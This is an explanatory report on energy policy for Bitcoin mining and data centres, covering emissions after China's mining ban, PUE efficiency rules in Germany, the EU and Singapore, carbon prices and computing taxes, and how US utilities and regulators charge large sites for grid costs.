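De Vries and colleagues found that Bitcoin's electricity caused more emissions per kilowatt-hour after the ban. They combined miners' locations with the average emissions of local power plants, and estimated that emissions rose 17%, from 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 in August 2021. The renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%. Miners had lost the hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan, where many used to move for the rainy season. In Kazakhstan, they relied on old, inefficient coal plants. De Vries told Fortune (2022) that coal there was 50% more carbon-intensive than in China.

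The dams kept generating electricity after the miners left. George and colleagues found that the mining provinces sent more electricity to the rest of China, partly because two very large dams opened at about the same time. Fossil-fuel generation in the four provinces fell by 3.8 TWh a month. It fell sharply in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang even though they gained little hydropower, so the new dams can't explain the whole fall. In the American mining states, fossil-fuel generation rose by about 2.1 TWh a month, and old coal plants ran for 1.8 more hours a day.

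Both findings can be right. Bitcoin's emissions per kilowatt-hour rose, while power plants in China and the United States together burned less fuel than they would have without the ban. The change in total fuel burned is the better test of the policy, though the result would be less favourable if the estimate included Kazakhstan. The rise in emissions per kilowatt-hour was also temporary. Cambridge's latest estimate is about 253 grams, although part of the fall since 2021 comes from asking miners about their power sources instead of using grid averages.

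### Kazakhstan's restrictions

Kazakhstan had about 18% of the world's Bitcoin mining in August 2021, according to data used by de Vries and colleagues. This mining drew roughly 2.4 gigawatts, a heavy load for a country of about 20 million people. When an internet outage hit the country in January 2022, Bitcoin's hashrate immediately fell by 15%, which suggests the estimate of Kazakhstan's share was about right.

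As power ran short, Kazakhstan's government began charging miners a levy on each kilowatt-hour in 2022 and required them to hold licences from 2023. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, which the Congressional Research Service was still using in April 2026, Kazakhstan accounted for only 2.6% of the power that firms reported. The same share of the whole network's power would be about 0.4 gigawatts. The survey overstates the American share, so Kazakhstan's true figure is probably higher, but even three times as much would be half its 2021 level. Some miners may have left because of the shortages, before the new rules took effect.

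World electricity use by Bitcoin miners rose over the same period, so the decline in Kazakhstan did not reduce the total. A government trying to prevent blackouts can still count this as a success, because it only needs miners to leave its own grid. Iran has restricted mining for similar reasons. A government can also limit miners' electricity use without expelling them, as Quebec did in 2019 when it capped the power available to them at 688 megawatts.

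### New York's moratorium

New York passed a narrower law after companies began reviving old fossil-fuel power plants to mine Bitcoin. Environmental groups had warned that 30 plants in the state could return to service this way. For two years from November 2022, the law barred the state from issuing new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power proof-of-work mining on site, and from renewing permits if that would allow such mining to grow.

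The law let existing plants keep running and did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid, so it could save electricity only by preventing new projects. There may have been few to prevent, because a bitcoin was worth only about $16,000 when the law took effect. A company that wanted to burn fossil fuel could also go to neighbouring Pennsylvania, which subsidised a firm that mined bitcoin with power from coal waste.

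The law also ordered a review of the industry's environmental effects. The state published a draft in 2025, after the moratorium had expired, so legislators could not use it to decide whether to extend the moratorium before it lapsed.

### Proposals that failed

In March 2022 the European Parliament considered barring companies from offering services for proof-of-work cryptocurrencies, but chose disclosure rules instead. Unlike a ban on mining, this ban would have discouraged Europeans from buying bitcoin. If it had lowered the world price by 10%, the most that miners everywhere could afford to spend on electricity would also have fallen by 10%. But Europeans might have used foreign exchanges, and nobody knows how much the ban would have lowered the price.

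The Biden administration proposed the 30% American tax in 2023, but Congress never passed it. The tax would have started at 10% and reached the full rate in its third year. For a miner paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the full tax would raise the cost to 6.5 cents, more than even the efficient Antminer S21 XP could earn from a kilowatt-hour in early December 2026. Many American mines would close or move at that price, and miners abroad would collect the rewards they gave up.

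A worldwide tax would have a very different effect from the American one. With bitcoin at $63,000 and electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, miners could afford at most 207 TWh a year, and a 30% tax on their electricity in every country would lower that to 159 TWh. By this calculation, the American tax looks much weaker as a climate policy than as a way to relieve American grids.

### Removing demand or moving it

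| Measure | Electricity use where it applied | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's redesign, 2022 | Fell from about 21 TWh a year to less than 0.01 | Other coins kept about 12% of the hashrate after five months |
| China's ban, 2021 | Fell by about 4.7 TWh a month | Use rose by 2.1 TWh a month in five American states |
| Kazakhstan's restrictions, from 2022 | Probably fell by at least half | Bitcoin's world total rose |
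| New York's moratorium, 2022–2024 | No measured effect | Miners could use the grid or other states |

Ethereum eliminated most of its miners' electricity demand because it stopped paying people to compute. Those miners could look for other coins, but the market for those coins was too small to support them. China shut down a much larger mining industry, but its ban did not change the Bitcoin reward, so anyone with a machine and a power supply abroad could still earn it.

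A fall in the bitcoin price also affects miners everywhere. In 2026, a price fall helped cause the third-deepest decline in mining difficulty since specialised machines took over, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*. Unlike a redesign, a price fall can reverse within months.

De Vries argues that moving Bitcoin to proof of stake would reduce the world's electricity use by more than the Merge did, because Bitcoin machines have no other use. He is right about the machines, but AI companies would probably take over some of the buildings and grid connections. The saving would therefore depend on whether those companies would otherwise have built somewhere else.

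## Can efficiency standards or carbon prices limit the energy use of data centres?

Efficiency standards and carbon prices are unlikely to limit the energy use of data centres much. Efficiency standards reduce waste at each site, but the German and EU rules don't restrict how many sites companies build or how much computing they do. A carbon price encourages power companies to burn less coal and gas, but electricity is such a small part of the price of AI that the charge would barely reduce demand for AI. Singapore has limited growth more directly by rationing permission to build data centres, though developers then built just across the border.

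### What a standard can target

A government can set efficiency rules for several parts of a data centre, and each rule leaves something out.

| Target | Possible rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Maximum PUE | How efficiently the computers work |
| Servers | Minimum computing per kilowatt-hour | Machines that sit idle |
| Utilisation | Switching off machines that have little to do | How efficient the busy machines are |
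| Waste heat | Minimum share of energy reused | The site's own electricity use |
| AI model | Maximum energy for a standard task | The number of tasks |

Most existing rules target the building rather than the servers. The building's efficiency can be measured by PUE, which needs only two energy readings, and the operator controls the cooling. Servers are harder to regulate because many operators rent space to customers who run their own machines, as Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* points out. *Policy development on energy efficiency of data centres* (2024), from IEA 4E, an intergovernmental programme on efficient equipment, gives shutting down underused servers as an example of a measure that no existing policy had used.

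The EU has had minimum standards for servers since March 2020, including limits on the power that many models draw when idle, but the idle limits exempt servers with built-in accelerators, the kind of chip that AI depends on. Idle power is one of the largest uncertainties in Berkeley Lab's forecast for American data centres.

### How a site can save electricity and score worse

Suppose a data centre's computers draw 10 megawatts and its cooling and other overheads draw 3, for a PUE of 1.3. The operator moves the work onto fewer servers and switches off the rest, which halves the computers' draw to 5 megawatts. If the overheads stay at 3, the site's total falls from 13 megawatts to 8, a saving of 38%, but its PUE rises to 1.6. Cooling would normally fall somewhat too, but the PUE would still rise unless the overheads also halved, and the operator could bring it back to 1.3 by switching the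 unneeded servers on again.

PUE also counts the electricity used by fans inside servers as computing. If liquid cooling replaced fans that drew half a megawatt at the original site and the other overheads stayed the same, total power use would fall to 12.5 megawatts, but the PUE would rise slightly, to 1.32.

PUE also does not reflect how power plants generate the electricity. A site with a PUE of 1.2 on a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour causes 960 grams of emissions for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while a site with a PUE of 1.5 on a hydropower grid that emits 50 grams causes 75 grams.

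A PUE limit can still give the owner of a badly cooled building a reason to improve the cooling. It works best when the computing load is steady and worst when operators are trying to save energy in the servers themselves.

### Germany's limits

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set some of the strictest rules for data centres in Europe. In June 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill that would relax several of them, according to *Data centre update* by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz.

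| Requirement | 2023 Act | June 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly PUE, sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
| Average yearly PUE, newer sites | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years of opening |
| Energy reused as heat, newer sites | 10%, rising to 20% for sites opening from July 2028 | Same shares, with more exemptions |
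| Renewable electricity | 50%, rising to 100% in January 2027 | 50%, rising to 100% in January 2030 |
| Smallest site covered | 300 kilowatts | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment |

An older data centre whose computers draw a constant 10 megawatts could use 8.8 gigawatt-hours more a year under the bill's limits than under the Act's, or about 7% more from 2027. The bill's new size threshold could have a larger effect. BNW (2026), a German association of sustainable businesses, warned that the threshold would exempt many small and medium-sized data centres from the rules altogether.

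The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), is meant to cut German rules back to the minimum that EU law requires. The government expects the whole bill, which covers many industries, to save businesses about €760 million a year. Parliament still had to approve the bill and could amend it.

An earlier draft from the economy ministry would have judged new buildings by their design PUE instead of their measured PUE. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated systems, objected, and the cabinet kept the measured figure. Operators reasonably complain that a new building may take years to fill with servers, and that a half-empty one tends to have a poor measured PUE. But a design figure can't show whether a cooling system performs worse than planned. Allowing four years to reach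 the measured limit gives operators time to fill the building while still holding them to its actual performance.

Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, complained that PUE is too narrow to be the only measure, because utilisation, reliability requirements and the type of cooling also matter. The example above supports its point about utilisation, but that is a better reason to add a server standard than to weaken the PUE limit.

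The waste-heat rule can save fuel elsewhere, but it doesn't reduce a data centre's own electricity use. A site that uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and must reuse 20% has to put 20 gigawatt-hours of heat to use, perhaps by warming nearby homes, which then burn less fuel. The heat is worth little without a customer nearby, and under the bill a site would be exempt if connecting it to a heat network made no technical or economic sense. Gleiss Lutz expects this exemption to be among the most widely relevant, since there is often no suitable customer. The exemption is meant to let large AI sites go where the grid has spare capacity.

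It is too early to judge whether these rules work. The first PUE limit for older sites was not due to take effect until July 2027, and sites opening from July 2026 had until at least mid-2028 to meet their limit.

### The EU's rating scheme

The European Commission adopted a rating scheme for data centres on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The scheme covers the roughly 770 sites that must already report their energy use, which are those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment.

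Each site will receive a public label with grades from A to G for PUE and for water use. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), gave an A to a PUE of 1.15 or less, a C up to 1.35, an E up to 1.7 and a G above 1.9. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the July draft kept this scale and required the first labels by 15 August 2027. The PUE grade of the site in the example above would drop from C to E after the site cut its electricity use by 38%.

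The July draft also moved the meter for computing energy closer to the servers, from the power distribution units to the racks. This should worsen PUE scores, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. If 2% of the 10 megawatts is lost on the way to the racks, the new meter reads 9.8 megawatts, and the PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.33.

A bad grade carries no penalty under the scheme. Linklaters expects banks and public buyers to use the labels, which could give owners a financial reason to improve. But the Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the grades for leaving out the efficiency of the computers. The Commission can consider adding server measures when it reviews the scheme by the end of 2028.

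Industry groups object that a single scale for all of Europe ignores the weather, as Peters (2026) argues for the technology industry association CCIA in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. A site in Seville does need more cooling than an equally well-designed one in northern Sweden, so the grade doesn't compare their engineering fairly. But the Seville site also uses more electricity as a result, and adjusting the grade for climate would hide that. Under the compromise in the March draft, the label shows how hot the location is beside an unadjusted grade.

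The renewable figure on the label has become easier to improve. In March the Commission proposed to count certificates only from plants no more than ten years old in the same electricity market zone, and to match them to consumption every 15 minutes where 15-minute certificates existed. The July draft dropped the time-matching for the basic figure and accepted certificates from connected zones, with a stricter figure shown separately. Mereu (2026) points out in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* that a site running on coal or gas power at night can therefore still appear fully renewable.

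### Minimum standards for Europe

The Commission is also considering compulsory standards. According to Mereu, the limits under discussion would require existing sites to have a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New sites would need a PUE below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of opening. On the draft scale, the limit for existing sites would rule out grades E, F and G. The Netherlands already requires new data centres to have a PUE of 1.2 or less.

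The European Commission plans to propose the standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Mereu expects them to become binding that quarter, but Parliament and national governments would first have to agree on a law. A consultation is open until 14 December 2026, and the study supporting the proposal runs until early 2028, well after the proposal is due.

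The industry is divided over whether to have such standards. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), calls them premature because several years of reliable data do not yet exist. This argument would be more persuasive if more operators had supplied the data. A Commission official told journalists that only about half of the 770 sites reported in 2026, up from a third in the first round. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a group of operators, supports well-designed standards that exclude the worst performers but wants limits on a sliding scale, Enlit World reports.

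Another proposed standard would require 100% renewable electricity. Sites that report already average 87% by the Commission's measure, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. If annual certificates count, many operators could comply by buying a few more, with little effect on the fuel that power plants burn.

Even strict PUE limits would not stop data centres' energy use from growing. European data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, and Mereu cites a projection of 114 TWh for 2030. If that projection assumed an average PUE of 1.4, lowering it to 1.2 would reduce the total to about 98 TWh, still 44% more than in 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity over five to seven years.

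Reusing data centres' waste heat can save energy elsewhere. The Commission estimates that half of the heat from Europe's data centres could warm about four million households. This is plausible, since half of 68 TWh would give each household 8,500 kilowatt-hours a year, but data centres produce much of the heat in summer or far from any heat network. Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026) cites a Commission study which found that only 8% of the EU's data centres recover heat.

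### China and Singapore

China has a compulsory PUE limit for data centres. A national standard that took effect in November 2022 sets three grades, at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and the last is the legal maximum. In July 2024 the government added a target of 1.25 or less for new large sites by the end of 2025, and 1.2 in its national computing hubs. Such limits favour cool inland regions, where cooling needs less power. Some of those regions, such as Inner Mongolia, burn a lot of coal, so a lower PUE there can come with higher emissions.

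Singapore sets an efficiency condition and also limits how much data-centre capacity can be built, whereas PUE rules in other countries don't cap total energy use. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019. When it reopened applications in 2022, companies had to compete for a small amount of capacity and promise a PUE of 1.3 or better. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders. If that much computing equipment ran constantly at a PUE of 1.3, the data centres would use 0.9 TWh a year.

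In 2024 Singapore announced that it would allow at least 300 megawatts more data-centre capacity. It also wanted all its data centres to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 within ten years, measured with the computers at full load. Measuring at full load avoids penalising half-empty buildings, but it reflects a site's actual energy waste less well than Germany's yearly average does. Regulators have since added a benchmark for liquid-cooled sites, according to *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026).

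Rationing worked in Singapore, but much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia, where developers have built a large cluster of data centres. Malaysia burns far more coal for electricity than Singapore does, so the limit protected Singapore's grid and land more than the climate.

### Does efficiency lead to more use?

Economists measure the rebound effect as the share of an expected energy saving that is lost to extra use. If a more efficient machine should cut electricity use from 100 units to 50, but people use it more and the total falls only to 70, the rebound is 40%. If the rebound is more than 100%, the gain in efficiency increases total energy use. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that greater efficiency had increased the use of coal in this way.

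Demand for AI appears to have grown faster than its efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 and AI-focused ones used 50% more. If each task needed a tenth as much energy, the amount of work must have grown about 15-fold for energy use to rise by half. Major model providers reported three times as many active users, which leaves a factor of roughly five for more requests per user and heavier work, such as video and agents. This estimate is rough because AI-focused data centres also train models.

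These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. AI also became more capable in 2025, and companies spent heavily on building and promoting it, so use might have risen sharply even if each task had needed as much energy as before. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains. From 2010 to 2018, by contrast, data centres' energy use grew little because efficiency gains offset nearly all the growth in their computing.

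The size of the rebound probably depends on what becomes more efficient. Couch estimates that AI uses 75 watt-hours of electricity per dollar customers spend. At the average American commercial price of 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for about 1% of what they pay. Better cooling that saved a tenth of a site's electricity could therefore cut prices by only about 0.1%, which would hardly increase demand. A more efficient model also needs fewer chips, which cost much more than electricity, so it could cut prices further. If it halved both the price and the energy of each task, and people then asked for twice as many tasks, the rebound would be 100% and no energy would be saved.

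A shortage of grid connections can also cancel the saving, whatever happens to prices. A site with a 100-megawatt connection and a PUE of 1.5 can run 67 megawatts of computers. Improving the PUE to 1.25 would let it run 80. Because connections are so scarce, many operators would add computers until they drew as much power as before, which would give them 20% more computing. Society still benefits if the extra computing is useful or replaces a less efficient site.

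Governments should therefore be wary of forecasts that rely mainly on efficiency gains to limit energy use. IEA 4E's report of January 2024 described a model in which the world's data centres would use about 230 TWh in 2023 and 250 TWh in 2030, because efficiency gains would largely offset the growth in data. The IEA's estimate for 2025 was already 485 TWh.

### Carbon prices at the power plant

A carbon price charges for pollution directly. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power plants must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. Plants include the cost in the price of electricity, so a data centre pays for carbon even though the system places no duties on it as an electricity customer.

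A fixed cap on emissions limits how much an efficiency rule can reduce them. If new data centres would push emissions 2 million tonnes over the cap, the allowance price rises until other plants and factories cut 2 million. If a stricter PUE rule later saves half a million tonnes, others can buy the spare allowances and emit that amount. The EU's system cancels some surplus allowances, so an efficiency rule there still cuts emissions, but by less than its electricity savings suggest.

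If a carbon price equals the damage from emissions and covers every power plant, there is no climate reason for a special rule on computing, as AIER argued when it opposed the tax on cryptocurrency mining. A rule for data centres alone would also leave out most of the power sector's emissions. The IEA projects that emissions from data centres' electricity will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035 but still make up only about 2% of the sector's total.

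A carbon price would affect Bitcoin mining much more than AI. At Muller's $190 a tonne, on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the charge is 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That adds about 0.6% to the price of AI at Couch's rate, so few customers would use less. A Bitcoin miner who pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay 12.6. If every country charged this much and all miners used such grids, the most electricity they could afford with bitcoin at $63,000 would fall from 207 TWh a year to 82.

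For AI, the charge would affect the source of the power more than the amount. A data centre that uses 1 TWh a year on that grid would pay $76 million a year for its carbon. It could avoid much of that by contracting for new clean power or choosing a cleaner grid. Either would cost far less than giving up the computing.

### Where a price at the source is not enough

Many data centres are in places with no carbon price or a very low one. The United States, for example, has no national price, although power plants in some states pay one. Where the price is absent or very low, an efficiency standard or a rule requiring new clean power can be worth having, even if a proper carbon price would be cheaper for society.

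A carbon price that applies only to large power stations may also not cover generators at data centres. The EU's emissions trading system includes sites whose fuel-burning equipment exceeds 20 megawatts of heat input, so a large gas plant beside a data centre needs allowances. A country that applied its carbon price only to grid electricity would give operators a reason to generate their own power from gas.

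Computing can move abroad as well. The EU charges importers for the carbon in goods such as steel, cement and electricity, but not for the carbon in an AI answer computed elsewhere. Suppose a company moves computing that uses 1 TWh a year from an EU grid that emits 200 grams of CO2 per kWh, with a carbon price of $80 a tonne, to a foreign grid that emits 500 grams and has no carbon price. The company saves $16 million a year in carbon costs, and emissions from its electricity rise by 300,000 tonnes a year. If other European companies use the allowances it no longer needs, world emissions rise by 500,000 tonnes.

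That risk is easy to exaggerate for AI. At Couch's rate, computing that uses 1 TWh of electricity earns about $13 billion, so saving $16 million on that electricity would seldom determine where a company builds. Grid connections and access to chips matter far more. For miners, the same saving of 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour could easily determine the location.

A carbon price also leaves some kinds of waste in place. The owner of a rented data centre chooses the cooling, but has little reason to make it more efficient if the tenant pays for electricity at cost. A PUE limit addresses that problem directly. A carbon price also does not cover the harm from a gas turbine's nitrogen oxides or the cost of the power lines that a new site needs. Singapore, which taxes carbon at 45 Singapore dollars a tonne in 2026, still limits new data centres because land and power are scarce.

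### Taxes and budgets for computing

The American proposal closest to a carbon tax on computing is the Clean Cloud Act, introduced in 2025 by the Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman. Besides the reporting duties described earlier, it would limit emissions per kilowatt-hour for data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The limit would fall to zero by 2035, and operators would pay a fee, starting at $20, for each tonne emitted above it. At the starting fee, a site that used 1 TWh a year and exceeded the limit by 100 grams per kilowatt-hour would pay $2 million a year, or 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

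This design is better than the failed tax on miners' electricity, because a site with clean power would pay nothing. But it would still charge a data centre for emissions that a factory on the same grid could cause for free. Its supporters can reasonably answer that Congress has repeatedly refused to put a price on carbon for everyone, and that demand is growing fastest at data centres.

Other proposals to tax AI have little to do with energy. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models, which the government would redistribute to people who lose out as AI replaces jobs. At Couch's rate, the tax would equal about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, five times what the $190 carbon charge would add. But it would be the same whether the electricity came from coal or hydropower, so it would give companies no reason to choose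 cleaner electricity.

A tax on the number of operations would have the same fault. Two companies that each performed 10²⁵ operations would pay the same tax, even if one used old chips and 30 gigawatt-hours of coal power and the other used new chips and 5 gigawatt-hours of wind power. The tax would encourage developers to do less computing, which may suit a government with other reasons to slow AI down, but a charge on emissions targets pollution more precisely.

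A carbon budget limits the quantity of emissions instead of setting a price. Ireland's electricity sector has a ceiling of 20 million tonnes for 2026 to 2030, half the amount for the previous five years. The ceiling binds the government rather than individual companies, and it sets no separate limit for data centres. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, so unless clean power grows as fast as their demand, other customers will have to use less or the country will exceed the ceiling.

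## Who should pay for the grid that large computing sites need?

American regulators increasingly want large computing sites to pay for the plants and lines that utilities build for them, even if the sites use less power than they promised. Ohio requires minimum payments from new data centres, Texas has passed a law on large customers, and federal regulators told six grid operators in June 2026 to justify or change their rules. These measures reduce the risk that other customers will have to pay, but don't remove it, because grid equipment lasts for decades and the contracts are much shorter.

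### What happens if a data centre doesn't arrive

A utility normally adds up its yearly costs, including a return for investors on the plants and lines it has built, and asks its regulator to approve rates that recover the total. The regulator divides the total among households, shops and factories, largely according to how much power they use and how much they need at the busiest hours. Equipment built for a new customer therefore raises everyone's rates unless that customer pays enough to cover it.

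Suppose a utility with a million other customers spends $1 billion on equipment for one data centre and must recover $100 million a year for 30 years. At full size, the data centre would pay $120 million a year towards those costs.

| What happens | Data centre pays | Effect on each other customer |
|---|---|---|
| It opens on time at full size | $120 million a year | Saves $20 a year |
| It opens at half size | $60 million a year | Pays $40 a year more |
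| It opens three years late | Nothing for three years | Pays $100 a year more for three years |
| It never opens | Nothing | Pays $100 a year more for 30 years |

The last case is the worst possible. Customers would lose less if the utility found another user for the equipment, or if the regulator decided that the spending was unwise and made shareholders bear some of the loss. But shareholders earn a return on whatever the utility is allowed to build, so the utility has less reason than its customers to doubt a developer's forecast.

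### Ohio's minimum payments

Ohio Power, which trades as AEP Ohio, is the utility whose queue shrank when it asked developers to commit money. It stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023 while it studied requests for 30,000 megawatts, about three times its existing customers' combined peak demand. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special tariff, or set of prices and terms, and ordered the utility to end the pause.

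Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a law firm's summary, gives the main terms for data centres that add more than 25 megawatts, including cryptocurrency mines:

- The customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. The old minimum was 65%.
- The contract allows up to four years for the site to grow to full size and then lasts at least eight more.
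- A customer who leaves early pays three years of minimum charges, and can't use this option until five years after the growth period.
- Customers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must put up collateral.
- Developers must control the land and pay for a study, and they must repay all construction costs if they cancel or delay by more than a year.

With the 85% minimum, the half-size data centre in the example would pay $102 million a year, enough to cover the cost of its equipment. Under the old minimum, it would have paid $78 million, and other customers would have had to pay the remaining $22 million.

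Some risk remains at the start and end of the contract. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that payments start at 50% of the contracted load in the first year and rise to 65%, 80% and 90% over the next three. A data centre that paid only those amounts would leave the utility in the example $66 million short over the first three years. It could leave after 12 years, when the utility would still have $1.8 billion of costs to recover.

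The tariff also covers only part of the cost. AEP Ohio owns wires but not power plants, so the minimum payments it collects don't offset the higher prices that data centres cause in PJM's capacity auctions. Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, does own power plants. According to EPRI, it proposed 14-year contracts for customers of 25 megawatts or more that use power steadily. Virginia's regulator approved a version in November 2025, with minimum payments of 85% for wires and 60% for generation.

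### Did the tariff remove speculative projects?

AEP Ohio's queue, already down to 13,000 megawatts from an original 30,000, shrank again once developers saw the full terms. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of the original total, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, as Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. This brings the new demand it expects to nearly 18,000 megawatts, 1.7 times the highest demand of recent years. About two-thirds of that total probably falls under the older, weaker terms.

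Manufacturers say the 30,000 megawatts was never a serious forecast. The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association told Evans that AEP Ohio had not used it for planning and had not changed the demand forecasts it gave PJM. If so, the shorter queue doesn't show that the tariff saved customers from paying for 24,000 megawatts of unneeded equipment. The association has an interest in the case, since its energy group supported a rival settlement and is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. But it was right about some of the utility's other numbers. The association's *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026) reports that AEP Ohio cut forecasts for several customer groups by as much as 33% after the regulator's staff found them overstated.

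### Who supported the Ohio tariff and who opposed it

The utility, Walmart, the staff of the Ohio regulator (PUCO) and the state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, signed the settlement that became the tariff. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data-centre business and the industry's Data Center Coalition signed a rival settlement (PUCO, 2025). In *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the Consumers' Counsel argues that the rival settlement would have shifted more of the cost onto households.

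Opponents object that the tariff singles out one industry. The regulator answered that data centres carry "a different type of risk, as well as an increased amount of risk". That is a reasonable basis for stricter terms, because a fall in demand for AI could affect many data centres at once, while the factories and shops a utility serves are in many industries. A rule based on size alone would still be fairer to small data centres and also cover very large factories.

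The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues against the tariff using the Ramsey rule, an economic principle that a utility should recover most of its fixed costs from the customers least likely to change their behaviour when prices rise. Households can't easily move, while data centres can go to Indiana or build their own power plants, so the institute thinks the tariff puts the highest charges on the wrong customers. The argument works for existing equipment that serves everyone, but it is much weaker for a line built only for a data centre, because the utility doesn't need to build the line if the charge drives the project away.

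### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, covers new sites that need 75 megawatts or more, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a first study, prove that they control the land and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. The disclosure lets a utility see when one project appears in several queues. The law also requires the state's utility commission to make large customers contribute to the cost of their grid connections.

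In an emergency, the grid operator ERCOT can order a large site to cut its demand or to run backup generators that can supply at least half of its power. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains that the generator rule applies to those that don't export to the grid. Running them frees power for other customers but can add to local air pollution, since many burn diesel.

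The queue kept growing after the law passed. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) reports that requests rose from more than 200 gigawatts in late 2025 to more than 438 gigawatts by the middle of 2026. That is five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. For a 500-megawatt site, the $100,000 fee is only $200 per megawatt, far too little to discourage a developer who plans to spend billions. Larger commitments depend on the commission's detailed rules, which were still a draft in March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

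ERCOT has also begun to study connection requests in groups. When engineers study projects one at a time, each new project can change the results for the others, and the engineers may have to start again. A group study shows how much demand an area can take, so ERCOT can divide the available capacity among the projects. The commission approved the first group, called Batch Zero, in June 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered that all data centres be audited before they could connect, and ERCOT then announced it would miss a deadline for sorting the projects, according to Soos (2026) in *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*.

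### The federal orders of June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked it to standardise how large customers connect to the grid. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days. This was less than the Trump administration wanted, as Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

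FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the order addressed to PJM, suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. FERC took the preliminary view that PJM's rules were unfair because they didn't clearly explain how engineers would study requests from these sites. It wanted the studies to take 60 to 90 days, and it wanted to discourage speculative or duplicate applications.

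FERC also wants a standard agreement under which the buyer of transmission service for a large site makes a minimum payment. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains that the payment would depend on the megawatts requested and would reduce the amount the line owner collects from other users. If the owner needs $500 million a year and the minimum payment is $40 million, other users would owe $460 million.

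However, the buyer of transmission service is usually a utility rather than the data centre. States still decide how a utility divides its costs among its customers, which companies may sell power to a data centre, and where developers may build one. The law firm Day Pitney points out that FERC is guarding against cost shifts between wholesale customers and leaving shifts between retail customers to the states. So FERC could charge the whole $40 million to the right utility, and a state regulator could still let that utility spread the cost over every household it serves.

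The orders don't cover most of Texas, where FERC has little authority, or regions without a grid operator, such as much of the Southeast. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC kept the wider rulemaking open for those regions.

PJM has found it hard to stay within these limits. It wanted to cut power during shortages to large sites that had not arranged matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC also turned down a request from PJM's market monitor to let PJM refuse large customers it couldn't reliably supply, RTO Insider reports. In November PJM proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection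 reforms at FERC*).

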